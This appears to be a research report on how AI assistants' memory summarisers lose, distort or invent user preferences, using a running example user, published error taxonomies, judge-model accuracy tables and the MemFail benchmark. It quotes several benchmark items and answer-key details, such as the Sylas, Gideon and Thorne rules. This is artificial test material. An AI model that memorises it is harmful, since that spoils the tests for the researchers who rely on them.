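# Errors in AI-written conversation summaries: how stored user preferences are lost, distorted or invented, and how to audit them

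## How an assistant turns conversations into stored preferences

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which are programs that generate text in response to input text. The model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. If ChatGPT can use in June something a user told it in March, it is because software saved a note and added it to the model's input. In most current products, a language model also writes the note. This report calls that model the summariser, the conversation it works from the source conversation, and each stored statement about the user a memory entry.

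Many of these entries record preferences, which are things a user wants, likes, avoids or requires, including standing instructions such as "ask before you book". People usually qualify a preference with a condition, an exception, a date or some doubt, but a short note has little room for these qualifiers. So the summariser may drop a preference, keep it without its qualifiers, or record one the user never expressed, and the assistant then treats the result as true in later replies.

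### An example conversation

Suppose a user named Ruth spends an hour planning a trip with an assistant. Six things come up that bear on her preferences:

- She eats no dairy after 6 pm, though earlier is fine.
- She used to hate window seats and now prefers them.
- She might go vegetarian next year.
- The assistant is to book nothing until she confirms.
- She asks for a peanut-free recipe for a friend.
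- The assistant suggests boutique hotels, and she does not respond.

A faithful record contains four preferences, each with its qualifier. The remark about peanuts concerns the friend, and the assistant suggested the boutique hotels, so neither belongs in the record as a preference of Ruth's. The details are ordinary, but almost every one can be shortened to a note that looks reasonable and is wrong: "avoids dairy", "hates window seats", "vegetarian", "avoids peanuts", "likes boutique hotels".

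### From conversation to reply

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for memory systems, describes any such system as three operations, after which the assistant answers. Here, H is the conversation history, M is the store of memory entries and Q is a new request.

1. **Summarise.** The summariser compresses H into a shorter version, H′, that holds what seemed worth keeping.
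2. **Store.** The system combines H′ with M to give an updated store, M′. It may add an entry, merge two, overwrite one or do nothing. If M already contains "hates window seats" from last year, that entry should give way here.
3. **Retrieve.** When Q arrives, the system picks a set of relevant entries, R, and inserts them into the model's input. Many systems do this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and return the entries whose numbers lie closest to those of the request.
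4. **Answer.** The model writes a reply from Q and R.

Suppose that a month later Ruth asks for a dinner idea and the assistant suggests a cheese gratin. The summariser may never have written down her dairy rule, the storing step may have discarded it, retrieval may have failed to fetch it, or the model may have received the entry and suggested the gratin anyway. Garg and colleagues count that last case as an error by the answering model, not the memory system. Ruth can't tell the four apart from the reply, so anyone who wants to know which one happened has to inspect the stored entries. Even then, the first two steps can be hard to tell apart because most open-source systems run them as a single operation.

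### Why systems condense at all

An assistant could instead keep every conversation word for word and show the model all of it. One obstacle is the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (roughly, pieces of words). *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a memory system of the same name, lists windows ranging from 128,000 to 10 million tokens and argues that larger ones only delay the problem, because months of conversations will outgrow them.

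Their other argument, which depends less on window size, is that people change the subject. A user might mention being vegetarian, spend hours on programming, then ask about dinner. By then, the one relevant sentence is among thousands of tokens of code. Models also use distant text less reliably than recent text, so the sentence may not affect the reply even if it is still in the input.

Retrieving stored memories also costs less than supplying the full history because it uses fewer tokens. Mem0, the company behind the system, reports an average of about 6,900 tokens per retrieval, against 25,000 or more for the full history. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, but there is little doubt that retrieval saves tokens.

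The least obvious reason to condense conversations is that preferences change. Garg and colleagues point out that a raw archive offers no natural way to forget or replace outdated information. Ruth's old complaint about window seats would stay in the archive alongside her new liking for them, and the model would have to work out which is current every time she flew. The archive does keep her exact words, though. A system that condenses gives up some of that fidelity in exchange for a smaller store that it can revise.

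### Extracted facts, running profiles and compaction

Summarising produces different things in different systems, and a qualifier faces different risks in each.

Some systems store separate facts. In the design Chhikara and colleagues published, Mem0 processes a conversation in pairs of messages, typically a user's message and the assistant's reply. The summariser receives the pair, the ten messages before it and a running summary of the whole conversation, and returns a list of candidate facts. For each candidate, the system fetches the ten most similar stored entries. A language model then chooses an operation: ADD a new entry, UPDATE an existing one with complementary detail, DELETE one that the new fact contradicts, or NOOP, which changes nothing. Ruth's remark about seats should trigger a DELETE for "hates window seats" and an ADD for "prefers window seats".

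In April 2026 Mem0 dropped the second half of this design, the reconciling step, which the company said was "where context got destroyed". It reported that overwrites had sometimes erased key information from the original fact, and that deletions had removed things that would have mattered later. The new version extracts facts in one pass and only adds to the store. Ruth's store would presumably keep both seat entries, which preserves the history but means the system must work out which entry is current when it retrieves memories and answers. Test results for Mem0 should therefore specify the version. *MemFail*, for example, describes the system with its older add, update and delete operations.

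A fact stored separately has to include its qualifier, because the system may retrieve it without the related facts. If the summariser splits Ruth's rule into "avoids dairy" and "dairy is fine earlier in the day", the system could retrieve only the first entry when asked for breakfast ideas.

Other systems keep a running profile, a single description of the user that a model rewrites as new conversations come in. ChatGPT now works this way. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a prose profile, split into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, that replaced a bulleted list. Prose can include qualifiers, as in "avoids dairy in the evening", but each rewrite may drop them, and a sentence drawn from a dozen chats can't be checked against any single one.

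Compaction happens inside one session. When a conversation grows too long for the context window, the software replaces it with a summary so that the model can continue. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that do long tasks by running code, searching and using other tools. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) takes OpenAI's coding agent Codex as its reference case and finds the same core design in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) defines compaction as a function that maps the current context to a much shorter one. The function can mask, which means dropping text by a fixed rule such as clearing old tool outputs, or it can summarise, which is the default in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Some developers have also begun to train models specifically for compaction.

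*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) calls such a summary a prediction about the session's future needs. That seems right, because the summariser has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the rest of the session will require. It also restates everything in a new voice, which can change what reads as settled and how cautious the agent should be. Tentative phrases such as "might go vegetarian next year" are vulnerable to these changes.

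Ruth's booking instruction is even more vulnerable. After compaction, an agent can reopen its files to recover the goal and its own progress, but, as *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) observes, the user's rules exist only in the context. If the summary omits "book nothing until I confirm", no file holds a copy. *Wait...what was I doing?* notes that, with compacted contexts generally, an agent that does not know what it has lost has little reason to look for it.

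### How ChatGPT and Claude write memory now

ChatGPT's first memory feature, saved memories, launched in April 2024. The model wrote entries during the conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user typing "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". The technology news site Thurrott quotes OpenAI as later saying that this list "often became stale" and could contain contradictions. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that drew on chat history, and on 4 June 2026 it announced a much stronger version.

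OpenAI calls this process "dreaming" and describes it in an announcement titled *Dreaming*. The system uses many conversations to build a current picture of the user, who doesn't have to say "remember". It also revises entries as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI lists the forms a preference can take: instructions about responses ("don't bring up Stan again"), personal constraints ("I'm vegetarian"), and implicit preferences, such as wanting local options because one lives near San Francisco. The system has to infer implicit preferences. Where someone lives is a reasonable basis for doing so, but Ruth's silence about boutique hotels is a much weaker one, and the announcement gives no rule for where inference should stop.

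ChatGPT also selects what to remember automatically. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), it keeps track of the details "it determines are most important", and paying Plus and Pro users get twice the previous capacity. Users can open and correct a memory summary, but OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes this as a high-level view that may omit details. Memory can also draw on past chats, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Where the option is available, users can go back to the old saved memories, so two ChatGPT users may have quite different kinds of memory store.

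The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the score for taking personal preferences into account rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent, and the score for recalling facts rose from 41.5 percent in 2024 to 82.8 percent. The remaining preference failures, about 29 percent, could come from any of the four steps. Because these tests grade the reply, we can't tell from the score how many failures began with a bad note.

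Claude has moved from a running profile to topic files. The profile was a synthesis of the user's chat history that the system refreshed every 24 hours. Anthropic's help article *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that a small number of Team and Enterprise organisations still have it. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date the change for everyone else to 25 August. Claude now adds topics to memory while the user is chatting. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that Claude keeps these topics as short files that the user can read, edit or delete. A topic file is something between a separate fact and a profile. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, shares the same memory when it runs in the cloud, so a preference that Ruth mentions in chat can affect tasks she delegates later.

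The timing of a note probably affects whether it includes the user's qualifiers. A model that writes a note mid-conversation may do so before the user adds "though earlier is fine", and must then amend it. A background process can read the finished conversation, but must reconcile it with many others at once. Neither company has published a comparison of how well the two methods preserve qualifiers.

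By default, Anthropic keeps sensitive subjects, including health, out of Claude's memory. It gives a gluten allergy as an example of something Claude will remember only if the user opts in. It is unclear whether Ruth's dairy rule counts as health information. If it does and she hadn't opted in, its absence from her topics reflects this policy rather than a mistake by the summariser. Anyone counting missing preferences would therefore need to know whether she had opted in.

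### Why a mistake stays

*KVMem* (2026), a paper on giving agents very large workspaces, makes a basic argument that applies to any lossy note. Condensing a history discards information, so two different histories can produce the same note. For example, Ruth might say "no dairy after 6 pm" in one history and "no dairy" in another. If both are condensed to "avoids dairy", no model, however capable, can recover the difference from the note. A longer note makes this less likely, but it takes up more of the context window that condensing was meant to save.

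The source conversation often still exists, but an assistant may not check it. OpenAI states that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, and "avoids dairy" looks complete, so it gives the assistant no reason to search. A stored preference can also outlast its source. According to Anthropic, memory entries from a Claude chat remain after the user deletes the chat, and deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete a saved memory created from it. If Ruth deleted her old trip-planning chats, the incorrect note could remain after the evidence against it was gone.

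Anthropic advertises that "a fix pays off everywhere", meaning that correcting one file corrects every later conversation. An error in the file can carry into later conversations too. If the friend's peanut-free recipe is stored as "avoids peanuts", that entry can shape every recipe Ruth asks for until she notices. She may not notice, because a recipe without peanuts looks like any other recipe. A wrong entry can also influence what the system writes next. In the design that Chhikara and colleagues published, the model compared each new fact with the entries already in the store, so an earlier mistake became part of the evidence for deciding what to keep.

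## The kinds of error, and how annotators classify them

Dropped, altered and invented preferences leave different evidence for anyone who later looks for the error. A dropped preference leaves none in the notes.

### Preferences that vanish or change meaning

An omission is a preference from the source conversation that is entirely missing from the summary. If Ruth's notes cover dairy and seats but not booking, her instruction to wait for confirmation is an omission. A summary has to leave most things out, and nobody would object that Ruth's notes lack the flight times she asked about. Whether a missing detail counts as an omission therefore depends on one's view of what the notes should have kept.

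In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trace wrong answers back through a memory system to the operation that caused them. Their tool also writes error reports, which they warn may contain small inaccuracies. Its report on Mem0 describes messages in which the user stated a lasting preference or constraint but the summariser extracted nothing.

In a distortion, the system stores the preference but changes its meaning. The simplest case is a lost qualifier, as when "no dairy after 6 pm" becomes "avoids dairy". The Mem0 report describes the same pattern with dates, where the summariser tended to keep an event's description and drop the phrase that gave its time.

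Over-general merging replaces something specific with a broader category. Suppose Ruth had also said that she loves sushi, and the summariser merged this into "likes Asian food". The assistant could then recommend a Sichuan restaurant to someone who can't stand chilli. In a milder, real case from the Mem0 report, a speaker named Dave said that fixing cars "makes me proud", but Mem0 stored that it made him feel "great". The answering model later repeated "great" when the correct answer was "proud".

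In a reversal, the summary stores the opposite of what the user said or now wants. Ruth's remark about window seats is easy to reverse because it contains both attitudes. A summariser that writes "hates window seats" has kept the wrong one.

A summary loses doubt when it turns "might go vegetarian next year" into "is going vegetarian". Strictly, this is also a lost qualifier, but dropping "after 6 pm" makes a real preference too broad, while dropping "might" records a decision that Ruth hasn't made. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), a study of AI meeting assistants, has two similar categories. "Overstated decision finality" means presenting an outcome as agreed when the transcript shows only tentative discussion. "Overconfident paraphrase" means turning vague remarks into definite claims.

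### Preferences the user does not have

An invention is a memory entry that nothing the user said supports. When an invention has an obvious origin in the conversation, "wrong attribution" is a more useful name for it. In Ruth's case, the entry about peanuts should have been attributed to the friend, and the one about boutique hotels to the assistant.

One defence against the hotel error is to extract facts only from the user's messages. Deng and colleagues note that Mem0's summariser had this instruction, which caused it to omit recipes, itinerary changes and venue lists that the assistant had supplied. The rule would presumably also cause problems whenever a user accepts a suggestion. If Ruth had answered "yes, always that kind", her message alone would not show what kind she meant.

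Other inventions come from inference. A summariser might store "lactose intolerant" because Ruth avoids dairy in the evening, though she could have several other reasons. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) calls this over-inference, where a model fabricates user attributes beyond what the evidence supports.

Errors can also combine. *MemGuard* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. The summariser turns this one experience into a general fact, "Ibuprofen is effective for headaches", and leaves out a warning that the drug can trigger symptoms in people with asthma. When the user later asks whether to take ibuprofen, the stored summary supports the unsafe answer.

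An assistant can attribute a fact to the wrong person even when the stored note is accurate. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) pooled ten long conversations from LoCoMo, a standard memory test, into one store of 13,435 facts. Three of the conversations had a speaker who shared a name with someone else in the store. For questions about those speakers, 54.3 percent of the prompts contained a fact from another speaker's conversation. Filtering by conversation partner cut this to 30.1 percent. Pooling strangers' conversations exaggerates the risk for a single user. But Ruth's store may also hold facts about her friends and family, and an entry that doesn't say whom it describes could cause the same confusion.

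A stale entry was once true, but nobody has updated it. Suppose a user now likes window seats, but the stored entry is "hates window seats". The entry is stale if the system wrote it last year, when it was correct, but it is a reversal if the summariser wrote it after this week's conversation. Annotators can tell the two errors apart only by the date the entry was written.

*Stale, Misattributed, or Late* also describes how updating can fail when a system files each fact under a key, a label for what the fact is about. If the model assigns no key to a revision, the stale value stays active alongside the new one. If it assigns the wrong key, the system can merge two unrelated facts and erase a preference that was recorded correctly and still current.

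### What the notes alone can reveal

Someone who reads only the notes can catch very few of these errors. The reader may notice two entries that contradict each other, such as "hates window seats" and "prefers window seats". An entry may also refer to a date that has passed, or be so vague that the reader questions it, such as "likes Asian food". Even then, the reader can't tell what the correct entry would be.

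An apparent contradiction may not be an error either. *MemConflict* (2026) points out that a store can hold preferences that apply only under certain conditions, alongside earlier states and later updates. "Avoids dairy in the evening" and "likes yoghurt for breakfast" can both be true of one person.

Annotators usually need the source conversation to detect an omission, a lost qualifier, lost doubt or a wrong attribution. For example, the entries "avoids peanuts" and "avoids dairy" are equally well formed and plausible, and neither shows that it is a friend who avoids peanuts or that the user avoids dairy only at a certain time of day.

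Unlike most readers, Ruth knows what she wants without consulting a transcript, so she would probably spot "vegetarian" at once. Omissions are harder for her because she has to remember what she told the assistant, with nothing on the screen to prompt her. She may also let "avoids dairy" pass because it is nearly right.

The source conversation for a stale entry is misleading because it agrees with the note. Any evidence against the note is in a later conversation, and there is none if Ruth changed her mind without mentioning it. An audit that compared each entry only with its own source would therefore pass all the stale ones.

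### One note, several labels

Published classifications sort these errors by different criteria. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) defines ten types of error on two levels, based on how a summary departs from the conversation.

Dialogue-level errors involve speakers and turns, where a turn is one message from one speaker. A summary can put turns in the wrong order, miss a turn, attribute words to the wrong speaker or assume something about a speaker's identity, such as gender. It can also present what someone said as established fact, an error called viewpoint distortion.

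Errors at the level within a turn concern content. "Wrong linking" means the summary joins items that did not belong together, and "changed meaning" covers exaggeration, misreading and any other alteration of what a speaker meant. The summary may also add something nobody said ("extrinsic conversation") or an outside explanation, such as a speaker's supposed motive ("extrinsic context"). "Missed conversation" applies if the summary leaves out any detail.

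Ramnath and colleagues describe the categories as mutually exclusive, but a lost qualifier can fit two of them. "Avoids dairy" misses a detail and, by missing it, changes what Ruth said. Viewpoint distortion fits memory poorly because almost every memory entry states what the user said as fact ("prefers window seats") and would therefore count as an error. Stating preferences as fact is mostly harmless, because Ruth is the authority on which seat she likes. The classification also has no category for stale entries, since it compares one summary with one conversation.

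The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) classifies errors by what the system was doing when they occurred. It divides memory failures into retrieval hallucinations, where the agent fetches irrelevant or non-existent information, and update hallucinations, where it wrongly modifies or deletes stored information.

The survey lists over-general summaries, missing details and distortions as causes of these failures, under the heading "inaccurate information writing". Another cause is bad merging, in which the system combines two memories that look alike but differ in an important detail. Lin and colleagues thus treat what this report calls a distortion as a cause of failure, while Ramnath and colleagues treat it as an error in itself. A newly written false entry does not fit neatly into the survey's scheme, because writing it neither modifies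 nor deletes anything.

Deng and colleagues use seven labels. Two cover faults in the test itself, either a wrong answer key or a wrong verdict from the LLM judge (the language model that marks the answers). The other five each name a stage in the memory system: extraction, update, deletion, retrieval or response. In an extraction error, the crucial information never entered the store. In an update error, the information was stored but a later revision damaged it, as when Mem0 kept the fact that a user had a new tennis racket but erased where the user had bought it. *HaluMem* (2025) similarly separates extraction, updating and question answering.

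Applying the published definitions to Ruth's notes gives quite different labels for the same case:

| Ruth's notes | Ramnath and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking instruction absent | Missed turn or missed conversation | Inaccurate writing, as a cause | Extraction error |
| "Avoids dairy" | Missed conversation or changed meaning | Inaccurate writing, as a cause | Extraction error, or update error if a later revision dropped the hour |
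| "Avoids peanuts" | Wrong linking, since the friend is not a speaker | Inaccurate writing, as a cause | No clear label |
| "Likes boutique hotels" | Speaker misattribution | Inaccurate writing, as a cause | No clear label |
| Last year's "hates window seats" | No label | Outdated memory | Extraction error if the new preference is missing, retrieval error if the system stored it but fetched the old one |

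Deng and colleagues have no label for inventions. All five of their stage labels describe how the information needed for a correct answer was lost or misused. The annotators also worked only on questions that the conversation could answer, but inventions are easiest to see when the right response is "you never told me".

Ha and colleagues did examine such questions, also on LoCoMo. They call it an unverifiability error when the conversation lacks the evidence and the model answers anyway, and they traced 97.7 percent of these errors to the stage that writes memory. When the conversation contained the answer and the model got it wrong, they traced 63.8 percent of errors to retrieval. Fixed rules assigned each error to the earliest stage that failed, GPT-5.2 chose a finer label, and human checkers agreed with 93 percent of those labels. The method probably inflates the 97.7 percent somewhat,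 because retrieval can't miss evidence that doesn't exist. Still, the result suggests that a classification built around lost information will undercount inventions.

In *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya classify errors in the assistant's replies as commission, omission, distortion or confabulation. Three annotators labelled Qwen3-32B's answers to all 500 questions in LongMemEval, a test of long-term memory in chat assistants. The model used retrieved memories and summaries and got 24.9 percent right, about the same as a commercial memory system running on the much older GPT-3.5.

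The annotators agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. They found that confabulation occurred even when the correct answer was in the model's input, so better retrieval alone would not eliminate it.

However, "omission" has a different meaning in their scheme, where it refers to a reply in which the model honestly signals that it failed to find something. Suppose Ruth's booking instruction vanishes from her notes and the assistant goes ahead and books. That is an omission by this report's definition but not by theirs, because the assistant didn't signal that it had failed to find anything. Omission rates from the two kinds of study are therefore not comparable.

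### What annotators found in 192 summaries

Research on summarisation errors focused on news articles for years before turning to dialogue. In *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization*, Zhu, Qi and Lau (2023) published the first dataset of dialogue summaries with detailed factual-error labels. The two existing detectors they tested scored only about 0.25 out of 1, averaged over six kinds of error. Later schemes added categories, though Ramnath and colleagues complain that some overlapped, such as a "contradiction" label that could apply to almost any other error.

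Ramnath and colleagues began with 200 conversations between people and an AI assistant, from a dataset Anthropic released in 2022. The topics included casual chat, requests for information and decisions. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote a one-paragraph summary of each, with instructions to be faithful and concise while keeping all necessary details. The team removed eight poor-quality cases, leaving 192 conversations of 4 to 20 turns, with summaries of 2 to 9 sentences.

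The annotators were full-time, in-house specialists in dialogue summaries. Two annotators marked whether each summary contained each of the ten errors, recorded a reason and identified the sentences at fault. The paper's authors then broke ties and corrected labels. They don't report how often the two annotators agreed, which is a serious gap because a label such as "changed meaning" requires so much judgement.

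At least one hallucination appeared in 70.3 percent of the summaries, where "hallucination" covers every error except viewpoint distortion and the two kinds of missing content. Hallucinations within a turn affected 62 percent of summaries, and those about speakers or turn order affected 24 percent. Most individual hallucination types appeared in roughly 15 to 30 percent of summaries, and viewpoint distortion appeared in 20.8 percent. No summary contained assumptions about a speaker's identity, perhaps because the speakers were labelled only "Human" and "Assistant".

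The summary also skipped at least one whole turn in 29.7 percent of cases and lacked at least one detail in 73.4 percent. Ramnath and colleagues call it extremely harsh to count every missing detail, and doing so would make no sense for memory notes, which should leave out most of a conversation. The figure for skipped turns is more relevant because a preference often occupies a single turn, but it isn't a rate of lost preferences, since the annotators did not record whether a missing turn contained one.

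Most of the turns that summaries missed came from the middle of the conversation, so a summary may miss an instruction that a user mentions in passing there. Added material tended to appear at the end of the summary, where the model often commented on what a speaker had been trying to convey. Changed meanings, wrong links and misattributed speakers mostly appeared in the middle of the summary.

Viewpoint distortion gathered at the start. People often opened by explaining why they wanted something, and the summary restated the explanation as fact.

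Some order errors changed when a user appeared to state a requirement. In one example, a person asked for fun shows to watch, the assistant suggested one on Netflix, and the person replied that they had Peacock, a different streaming service. The summary began with a request for shows on Peacock, so the assistant seemed to have ignored a requirement that the person had not yet stated. For stored preferences, order matters most when someone corrects themselves. If a summary puts Ruth's current liking for window seats before her old dislike of them, a reader could take the dislike as current, even though neither statement has changed.

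### How well language models spotted the errors

The team then asked four language models to judge the summaries, giving them the conversations and a definition of each error with examples. The team scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed summaries it catches and the share of clean ones it passes. Guessing scores 50 percent. The figures below measure how well the models decided whether a summary contained the error anywhere.

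| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed turn | 82.9 | 60.3 | 64.3 | 54.8 |
| Wrong turn order | 78.4 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| Viewpoint distortion | 78.0 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 57.4 |
| Extrinsic context | 72.9 | 73.2 | 63.6 | 63.5 |
| Speaker misattribution | 70.8 | 72.9 | 69.7 | 58.7 |
| Wrong linking | 68.8 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 57.5 |
| Extrinsic conversation | 62.8 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 50.0 |
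| Changed meaning | 55.0 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 47.8 |

When asked only whether a summary contained any hallucination, the judges scored between 61 and 68 percent with Ramnath and colleagues' detailed definitions in the prompt, and between 60 and 66 percent with only a basic definition. Llama did better with the basic definition. The detailed definitions helped somewhat more when the judge had to identify the faulty sentence, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 58.4 to 62.5 percent.

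The models score lowest in the table on changed meaning, which is also the error that matters most for preferences because it includes reversals, lost doubt and over-general merging. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models were more lenient than the annotators, who labelled this error fairly strictly. That seems plausible, but without a figure for agreement between annotators, we can't tell how much of the low score is due to weak judges and how much to labels that two careful people would dispute. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may do better.

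## Controlled tests of whether qualifiers survive

Careful annotators can disagree about whether a summary has changed someone's meaning. Researchers can avoid much of this disagreement by planting a qualifier in a text, letting a memory system store the text, and then asking a question whose answer depends on the qualifier. Garg and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built *MemFail* this way. Two of its five datasets contain a planted condition, a third contains several planted preferences that are compatible with each other, and the other two use long character sketches and chains of linked facts.

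### Rules that hold only under a condition

Each item in the Conditional-Facts datasets starts from a rule that a character does something only under a certain condition. A language model then wrote a short essay that included the rule and unrelated facts about the character. In one essay, a negotiator named Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. The question is whether he would draw one when he has just finished meditating. The correct answer is no, but a system that stored only "Sylas draws elaborate maps" would steer the answering model towards yes.

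Garg and colleagues drew the conditions from a list of 32 types, such as time of day, mood, company and workload. They also required questions that nobody could answer from common sense. Ruth's dairy rule would meet this requirement, because a stranger couldn't say whether she would want yoghurt at nine in the evening.

The Easy and Hard versions have 100 questions each. In the Easy version, one sentence contains the whole rule, so a system can succeed by copying it. The Hard version splits the rule into three sentences separated by unrelated material. One sentence gives the behaviour, one gives the condition and one links the two. In the essay about a man named Gideon, for example, the first of the three describes him painting tiny sailboats inside used teacups. The second describes him becoming nostalgic when childhood keepsakes turn up, and the third places the painting in "those wistful,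 quiet moods". The model that wrote the essays was told not to use "if", "unless", "only when" or similar phrases.

People state preferences this way too. A user might mention that she has given up yoghurt, complain ten messages later about stomach trouble in the evenings, and connect the two only in passing.

The linking sentences in the Hard essays use phrases such as "usually" and "most of the time", but the answer key contains only definite yes-or-no answers. Someone who had read the whole Gideon essay could reasonably answer "probably" and be marked wrong. Some errors on the Hard version may therefore come from the wording of the essays rather than from the memory systems.

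Garg and colleagues attribute any gap between the Easy and Hard versions to how the rule is distributed, since both use the same characters and conditions. But the comparison is not fully controlled, because the correct answer is "no" for 68 of the Easy questions and only 51 of the Hard ones, and the Hard essays are almost 50% longer.

### Finding where a qualifier was lost

The memory system first receives each essay in a separate conversation. In a new conversation, it retrieves the entries most relevant to the question, and GPT-5-mini answers with those entries in its input. Garg and colleagues used the same answering model throughout so that differences in the scores would come from the memory systems.

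GPT-5-mini also acts as the LLM judge, and in a hand-graded sample it almost always agreed with people about the type of error. The judge sees the whole store, the retrieved entries, the question and the correct answer. For Conditional-Facts it makes four checks in order and stops at the first failure:

1. Is there some trace of the rule in the store? If not, the judge records a storage error.
2. Does the stored version keep the critical details, such as the exact condition? If not, it records a summary error.
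3. Did the system retrieve the rule for this question? If not, it records a retrieval error.
4. Did the answering model use the rule correctly? If not, it records a reasoning error.

In one published failure, Thorne builds miniature clockwork automatons "only when his motivation is 8 out of 10 or higher". The system retrieved one note about his automatons and another about a motivation chart on his workshop wall, with stickers for weeks when his focus spikes. Asked whether he would start an automaton with his motivation at about 5 out of 10, the answering model replied that he probably wouldn't begin a full build but might tinker, when the correct answer was no.

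The stored notes still mention the behaviour and the condition, at least partly, so the rule passes the first check. It fails the second because the notes no longer include the threshold. The error comes from the notes rather than the answering model, which could not have inferred the threshold from its input.

The published example includes Thorne's rule but not the essay the summariser read. The two notes look like separated sentences from a Hard essay, which could not have contained the words "only when". If so, the threshold may already have been less exact in the essay than in the rule.

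The first check is lenient because the judge has access only to the final store, not to the separate summarising and storing steps. For Hard items, the judge must accept paraphrase, heavy compression, a rule scattered across several entries and a condition attached to the wrong character. A strict check would record almost every damaged rule as a storage error, leaving almost nothing for the second check to find. If the summariser garbles a fact and the system then writes nothing, the two errors can't be separated, and the judge records a storage error by convention.

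The Easy version is stricter on this point. Its judge's instructions require the condition to be present before a rule counts as stored, so "Sylas draws elaborate maps" would be a storage error. Even on the Hard version, a condition missing from the entire store counts as a storage error.

The published examples make storage failures and summary failures even harder to tell apart. A character named Pixel watches birds only on the kitchen windowsill, but the stored notes describe Pixel as often drawn to it. Garg and colleagues list this as a storage failure. They list a very similar case as a summary failure. In that case, Captain Aurelio recites a proverb only when someone offers him black tea, but the notes mention a cup and omit the tea. Anyone using *MemFail* to study lost qualifiers should probably combine the two categories.

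Neither label shows what kind of qualifier the system lost. *FACTWASH* (2026), a checker that compares a stored note with its source, has separate checks for a dropped "if", a lost hedge, a missing date, a missing speaker and a denied claim stored as true. If no source sentence matches a note, the checker marks the note as uncheckable instead of passing it.

### How four memory systems failed

Garg and colleagues tested the open-source systems Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem. They chart accuracy and error types without printing the values, and they describe the patterns in words.

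| System | What it stores | Where it did well | Where it did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Separate facts, which a model adds, updates or deletes | Several compatible preferences | Details from long texts, which often never reached the store |
| A-MEM | Descriptive notes with links between them | Fewer summary errors | Used far more tokens without retrieving better |
| SimpleMem | Compressed statements in a searchable list | No particular strength reported | Over-compressed the Hard essays, as the other three did |
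| StructMem | A graph of people, things and their relations | Conditional rules and chains of facts | Several compatible preferences |

The paper is inconsistent about SimpleMem. One table describes it as keeping messages verbatim, but elsewhere the paper describes it as compressing them.

Summary errors were the main problem in the Hard version. All four systems either altered the original message or removed precise details from it. Three of them did the same to the character sketches, which are 10 or 15 sentences long. The fourth, Mem0, failed to record everything in the sketches because its model has to call a tool for each change to the store, and it made too few calls when the text was long.

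Garg and colleagues report counts for the hand-graded sample of 364 judgements, pooled across all datasets and systems. The human graders marked 150 as correct. Of the 214 failures, 106 were retrieval errors, 56 were storage errors and 52 were summary errors. The storage and summary errors, which arose in what the systems wrote, made up about half of the failures. That proportion reflects the mix of tasks and is not an estimate for real assistants.

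The sample contained no reasoning errors, probably because most of the questions only require the model to apply a rule or list preferences. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether assistants rely on memories when they shouldn't, the answering model has to decide whether a memory applies, and 61 to 62 percent of the errors by Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory.

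### Preferences that should coexist

Coexisting-Facts tests a different risk, that a system reconciling new facts with old ones will treat "likes ramen" as a correction to "likes pizza" and delete the earlier preference. Each of the 100 items gives the user two to five preferences in one category, such as foods or music genres, with each preference in a separate conversation. In the item about hats, the user wears a fedora to dress up, a beanie on chilly days and a bucket hat on sunny weekends. The user then asks which hats to pack for a week of mixed weather, and a correct answer must include all three.

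The systems mostly avoided overwriting preferences. Mem0 recorded these one-sentence preferences accurately, even though it seemed the most likely to overwrite them because it can delete entries. Garg and colleagues found that most systems failed at retrieval, where they returned only some of the preferences. The reconciling step, which Mem0 later dropped, may still cause harmful overwrites that appear only with longer use.

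The statements in Coexisting-Facts contain qualifiers, but the judge checks only that each preference remains identifiable, not whether the qualifiers survive. Turning "sushi" into "Asian food" counts as an error, but reducing the beanie statement to "likes beanies" would pass.

If the system has stored Ruth's dairy exception as a separate entry, it can still miss the exception by retrieving only some of the relevant entries. *EvoMemState* (2026) examined questions that required several memories linked by updates, conflicts or constraints. MemoryBank, LightMem and Supermemory failed to retrieve all the relevant information in 58 to 62 percent of cases.

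### More entries and stronger models

Garg and colleagues varied the number of entries that each system retrieved. Retrieving more entries helped on tasks where retrieval errors were common, but made little difference where summary errors were the main problem. Extra retrieval can't recover Thorne's threshold, for example, if no entry contains it.

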